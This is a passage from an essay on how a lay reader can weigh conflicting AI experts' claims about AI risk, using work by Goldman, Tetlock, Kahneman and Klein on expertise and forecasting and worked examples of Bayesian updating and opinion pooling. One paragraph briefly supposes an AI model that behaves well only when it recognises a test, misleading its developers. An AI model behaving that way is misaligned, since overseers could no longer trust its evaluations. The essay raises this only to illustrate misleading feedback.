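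Judging experts by how they answer objections works best when two of them talk at length, as Erdil and Kokotajlo did. It works badly when they give separate interviews, because readers can't tell whether an expert has no answer to an objection or has never heard it. LeCun, for instance, blames the Hugging Face break-in on bad engineering. Readers could learn something from his answer to the objection that bad engineering is itself a reason to worry, but not from his calling Amodei deluded. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. A layperson may also need some expertise to tell a real answer from an evasion.

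Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the field's methods and accept its basic findings. The Turing Award is a good reason to believe Hinton, Bengio or LeCun about how neural networks learn, but a much weaker reason to believe them about what governments should do, a subject on which the award committee did not assess them. Because all three have the award, it can't help a reader choose between them.

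Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for judging experts, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. In his example, most people in 2000 could not tell whether a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 was right, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Predictions that AI will win a mathematics contest can be checked in the same way. If a prediction that AI will kill everyone came true, nobody would be left to check it, and if it is false, no date will arrive on which a sceptic can prove that it will never happen. Past forecasts therefore help readers decide whom to believe about AI's capabilities much more than whom to believe about its dangers.

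### Speakers who would say it anyway

Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports on research funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent when drug companies had paid. Part of the gap may not reflect bias, since companies may pay mainly for studies of their most promising drugs. But when almost none of a source's reports contain bad news, another report without any is not very informative.

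Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if the danger is real) / (chance of the statement if it is not)

Suppose a reader puts the chance of some danger from AI at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9. An executive who gains from sounding alarmed has a 90 percent chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 60 percent chance if it is not. The warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, which raises the reader's odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. A reluctant speaker has a 30 percent chance of issuing the same warning if the danger is real and a 5 percent chance if it is not. That warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the reader's estimate to 40 percent. The same calculation works for reassurances. All the probabilities here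 are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of the statement if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | The reader's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Warns reluctantly | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Reassures readily | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Reassures reluctantly | 0.05 | 0.3 | 2% |

A statement is especially informative when it goes against what the speaker usually says. If the people in the first and third rows always either warn or reassure, then reassurance from the person who warns readily would lower the estimate from 10 to 3 percent, and a warning from the person who reassures readily would raise it to 31 percent. A warning from Huang would therefore deserve much more attention than another one from Amodei, and a statement from Amodei that the danger had passed would mean more than Huang repeating that there was little to fear.

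A statement deserves no weight only if the speaker would have been exactly as likely to make it had it been false. An interest in making the statement isn't enough to show this, though people often dismiss statements entirely on that basis. Even when an interest does make a warning worthless, the warning is not evidence of safety.

Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect than a bias in one person. AI researchers of every opinion gain money and status if people believe AI is important. Comparing those who promise great benefits with those who fear catastrophe wouldn't reveal a bias caused by this incentive, because both groups would have it.

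### Counting opinions that share a source

When hundreds of experts agree, multiplying together the effects of all their statements can overstate the evidence, because the experts may not have formed their opinions independently. In Goldman's example, followers believe whatever their guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right. A follower who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time also adds nothing, as long as he agrees just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

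A second opinion counts only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have separate evidence, as another eyewitness would, or may have examined the first person's reasons closely enough to reject bad ones.

Most experts are neither followers nor fully independent. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity equally well, and let *r* be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. A standard result in statistics is that the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of

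*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures by 2 August 2026. The values of *r* below are invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Number of opinions | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,324 | 93 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation *r* between signers' opinions is only 0.1, all 1,324 signatures count as about ten independent opinions. The total can't exceed 1/*r*, which is ten here, so the first hundred signatures provide nearly all the weight and the other 1,224 together add less than one opinion. The formula is only a rough guide here, because a signature isn't a numerical estimate.

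Even if each speaker is the kind who warns readily, ten independent warnings would raise a reader's estimate from 10 to 87 percent, while two would raise it only to 20 percent. The weight of a long list of signatures therefore depends heavily on how independent the signatories are. Anthropic's staff use the same unreleased models and talk to one another every day, so another 50 signatures from them would probably add less weight than a few from companies that have argued against a slowdown. The same applies to dissenters who have taken their argument from LeCun.

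Goldman concludes that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He would not advise a layperson to believe creationists about evolution even if they outnumbered the biologists.

### Whether building AI teaches people to forecast it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. Over many years, he collected about 28,000 predictions from roughly 280 people whose work involved forecasting, such as economists, political scientists and intelligence analysts. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same.

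The experts in Tetlock's study typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, but they were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. They did beat a group of undergraduates, so knowledge helped up to a point, which Gardner and Tetlock place near the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. The study may be a little unfair to experts because, as Collins suggests in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they probably gave many of their answers off the top of their heads, with nothing serious at stake.

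The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock calls the better ones foxes, who draw on many kinds of information and often doubt themselves. He calls the worse ones hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything and more often call things certain or impossible. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the results, also reports a mild negative correlation between how well known experts were and how accurate their forecasts were. The AI experts the public hears from most may therefore be slightly less accurate than their colleagues.

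LeCun's case for world models and the belief that larger language models will lead to superintelligence both seem like the ideas of hedgehogs, forecasters who rely on one big idea. But hedgehogs are sometimes right, as were the few language researchers in 2022 who relied entirely on scaling and anticipated the next few years better than the doubtful majority did. Thinking style is a poor guide to who is right in any single dispute, even though it helps predict accuracy across a large group of forecasters.

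Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career finding flaws in expert intuition, and Gary Klein had spent his studying its successes, but they were surprised to find that they agreed about when to trust it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that the situation must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in a unit for newborn babies met both conditions and could spot dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, while long-term political forecasters meet neither condition.

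Kahneman and Klein also found that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid bills may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. People can't easily tell which of their intuitions come from skill, so a speaker's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

An AI researcher's work also includes tasks with very different feedback:

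| Task | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Getting a model to train well | Clear, within hours or weeks |
| Predicting a test score next year | Clear, but only after months |
| Predicting when AI will automate all AI research | Clear only once it has happened |
| Judging the danger of losing control of AI | A few incidents, which experts interpret differently |
| Judging whether a slowdown would help | Slow, and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise |

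People who build AI have the right kind of practice for the task in the first row, and some of it for the second. For the other three, nobody has had enough practice to be trusted on experience alone. AI researchers' arguments about those tasks may still be right, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a person can reason well about something new. But the strength of those arguments then depends on the reasoning, and the researchers' experience building AI systems adds little to it.

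Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. An AI company could be misled in a similar way if its model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Each test the model passed would then give its developers more confidence than they should have.

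People can also interpret almost any outcome as confirming what they already thought. According to a summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, he watched political advisers on the left and the right explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Amodei and LeCun each interpreted the break-in at Hugging Face to fit what he already believed.

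Judging AI policy takes more than technical knowledge. Arms inspectors know more than AI researchers about how governments cheat on treaties, and economists know more about how companies respond to a limit. But both need AI researchers to tell them what a company could hide in a small data centre. When a scientist says that AI is dangerous and that governments should therefore pause it, a reader can trust the scientist on how the technology works and consult these other experts about the pause.

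The philosopher Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that appeals to expert opinion are generally weak because experts have much the same biases as novices. That seems too pessimistic about the nurses, and about an engineer who says a training run is going wrong, but it is much closer to the truth about forecasts for 2040.

### Disagreement between equals

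Hinton and LeCun seem about equally qualified to judge deep learning, and they disagree about its dangers. Philosophers have studied what people should believe in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) uses the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. There are four main views about how they should respond:

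- On the Equal Weight View, each friend should become about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. She may discount her friend's answer only for a reason independent of the disagreement, such as that the friend has been drinking.
- On the Steadfast View, she may reasonably keep her opinion, perhaps because she has evidence she can't share, or because everyone has to rely on their own judgment in the end.
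- On the Justificationist View, it depends on how strong her reasons were to begin with. If a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, she should conclude that something is wrong with the colleague.
- On the Total Evidence View, the original evidence counts as well as the two opinions. If the evidence supports a 30 percent probability and two people misread it as 70 and 90 percent, they should not simply settle on 80.

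Amodei could defend keeping his view when other experts disagree by pointing to what he has seen inside Anthropic. The usual reply is that the other side has private evidence too. LeCun, for instance, has decades of experience with what various AI methods can't do.

Unlike the experts, a reader has no opinion of his own to be steadfast about, and LeCun's trust in his own judgment gives nobody else a reason to prefer it to Hinton's. A reader can sensibly start by giving the two equal weight, then adjust for independent reasons such as their track records, their interests and the kind of practice they have had. The other views add two exceptions. A reader can discount an expert who denies something well established, such as that AI can prove new theorems, and a reader who understands the arguments should weigh them rather than just average the conclusions.

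Even if no two experts are exactly equal, not knowing which of them is better placed may call for the same response as knowing that they are equals, according to the Encyclopedia. The debate over whether equals should move towards each other's opinions isn't settled. Critics have already written an "obituary" for the view that they should, as Justin notes in *More Hope for Conciliationism* before defending that view.

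### Combining a high estimate with a low one

A reader who gives two experts equal weight still has to choose how to combine their estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another at 20 percent (both figures are invented). Their average is about 10 percent. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. The odds here are 1 to 999 and 1 to 4, so the result is about 1 to 63, or 1.6 percent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the same method as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

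The two answers differ by a factor of more than six, and each is right in some circumstances. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which rule gives the correct probability when we know how the estimates were produced.

Averaging two experts' estimates is correct if exactly one of them is working from the right assumptions and nobody knows which. For example, two engineers might assess a bridge from different sets of drawings, one of them out of date. If each set is equally likely to be current and one engineer gives a 20 percent chance of collapse, the overall chance is at least 10 percent, however safe the other engineer thinks the bridge is.

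The geometric mean is the correct way to combine two experts' estimates if both are reporting on the same evidence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets the geometric mean as averaging the experts' evidence.

If the experts started from the same probability and then saw separate evidence, a reader should combine the evidence instead of averaging anything. Tammet and his colleagues give the formula

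combined odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − *π*)/*π*

where *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the two experts' odds and *π* is the probability they started from. If both started at 10 percent, the sceptic has found strong evidence of safety, and the combined estimate is 0.2 percent. If both started at 0.1 percent, the sceptic has found nothing either way. The worried expert has then found the only evidence there is, and the answer is 20 percent. So a reader needs to know whether a sceptic's low figure is something he learned or just where he began. Many sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project seem to have begun with a low figure, since they considered extinction an extraordinary claim.

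A single extreme expert can also distort the result of either method. If the sceptic gave Ng's figure of one in 10 million instead of 0.1 percent, the average would still be 10 percent, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.016 percent. If the worried expert said 90 percent instead of 20, the average would jump to 45 percent and the geometric mean to about 9. It is therefore easier to exaggerate a danger when readers use the average, and easier to minimise it when they use the geometric mean.

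Forecasters sometimes "extremize" a combined estimate by moving it further from 50 percent. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters hold different information, because each knows only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. Extremizing a combined AI forecast that is already below 50 percent would lower it. But this makes sense only if the low estimates come from information, and much of the disagreement seems to come from different starting assumptions.

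The dispute about AI resembles both the bridge case and the shared-evidence case. Some experts see AI as a tool and others as an agent that could escape control, and if only one picture is right, averaging is appropriate. Yet the experts have mostly read the same papers and seen the same incidents, which favours the geometric mean. Given these two estimates, a reader who can't tell which case is closer could reasonably choose anything from about 1.6 to 10 percent. Adopting the sceptic's 0.1 percent would be much harder to justify.

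### Acting before experts agree

A doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication can suspend judgment about which is better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she can't avoid choosing what to do, because the patient goes without surgery while she thinks it over. A government that waits for AI researchers to agree is also choosing to let development continue at its present speed.

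People draw two bad conclusions from the lack of consensus. Some say that a risk experts disagree about is too speculative to act on. But if half the experts put it at 20 percent, a reader has no good reason to treat it as zero. Others say that because the danger might be enormous, almost any measure against it is justified. This ignores whether the measure would work and what it would cost. A measure is worth taking if

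*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *f* the fraction of that risk the measure removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 1,000 units. A cheap measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, while a costly one costs 30 units and removes half of it.

| | Cost | Benefit if *p* is 1.6% | Benefit if *p* is 10% | Worth taking if *p* is above |
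|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measure | 1 | 1.6 | 10 | 1% |
| Costly measure | 30 | 8 | 50 | 6% |

The cheap measure is worth taking at both probabilities, so people who combine the experts' estimates differently can still agree on it. The expensive one is worth taking only at 10 percent. Someone who fully accepted the sceptic's estimate of 0.1 percent would reject both.

Gardner and Tetlock make a similar comparison for asteroids. Finding and tracking most of the dangerous ones would cost a few hundred million dollars, while defences in orbit would cost trillions. People would also learn from tracking whether they need the defences. Outside evaluators at AI companies could have the same advantage, because their findings would help a government decide whether a longer and more expensive slowdown was necessary. The formula leaves out this benefit, so it undervalues measures that produce information.

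But a measure that removes none of the risk is not worth taking, however small its burden, and evaluators whom a company can ignore might remove almost none. Some drawbacks are also easy to miss, such as the loss of competition if a rule protects the leading companies. If *p* is 10 percent, the less burdensome measure yields a net gain of 9 units and the more burdensome one a net gain of 20, so a government that could take only one of them should choose the more burdensome one. Waiting for better information is also dangerous if the catastrophe could happen first.

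Gardner and Tetlock would like advocates in any policy dispute to state in advance what results they expect and what would make them admit they were wrong. Before frontier companies began a 90-day wait, for example, its supporters could say what they expected safety researchers to learn in that time, and its opponents could say how much ground they expected China to gain.

### Questions to ask of a new statement

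A reader who comes across a new expert statement about AI can ask:

1. Is the expert describing what AI can do now, forecasting what it will do, estimating a danger or recommending a policy?
2. Has the expert had practice at that particular task, with clear feedback?
3. How likely would this person have been to say the same thing if it were false?
4. Does the expert have separate evidence, or is this another version of an argument that others have already made?
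5. How has the expert answered the best objection?
6. What does the expert expect to happen, by when, and what would change their mind?
7. If the expert recommends a measure, would it still be worth its cost if the danger were ten times smaller, and would it be enough if the danger were ten times larger?
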